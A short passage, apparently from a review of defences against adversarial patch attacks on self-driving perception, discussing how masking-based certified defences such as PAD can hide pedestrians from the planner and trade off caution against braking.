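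The more basic problem is that the masks can hide things the planner needs to see. Lu and colleagues' certificate guarantees consistency, but it guarantees success at the task only if the robot would also succeed when acting on the masked images. That condition is doubtful on a road. If a 300-pixel mask completely hides a pedestrian, the planner may choose to carry on, and adding a second mask cannot reveal the pedestrian. Carrying on would then be consistent and could be certified, even with no attacker present. A designer could instead require the most cautious of the consistent paths, but the vehicle would brake more often.

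Ordinary masking has a milder version of this problem. A correctly placed mask might hide a quarter of a nearby van, which is probably tolerable, since DERAIL's random patches hid the same area and hardly changed the collision rate. Misplaced masks are more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD tends to mistake people for patches and paint over them, so it could hide a pedestrian from the planner even when no patch is present. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.
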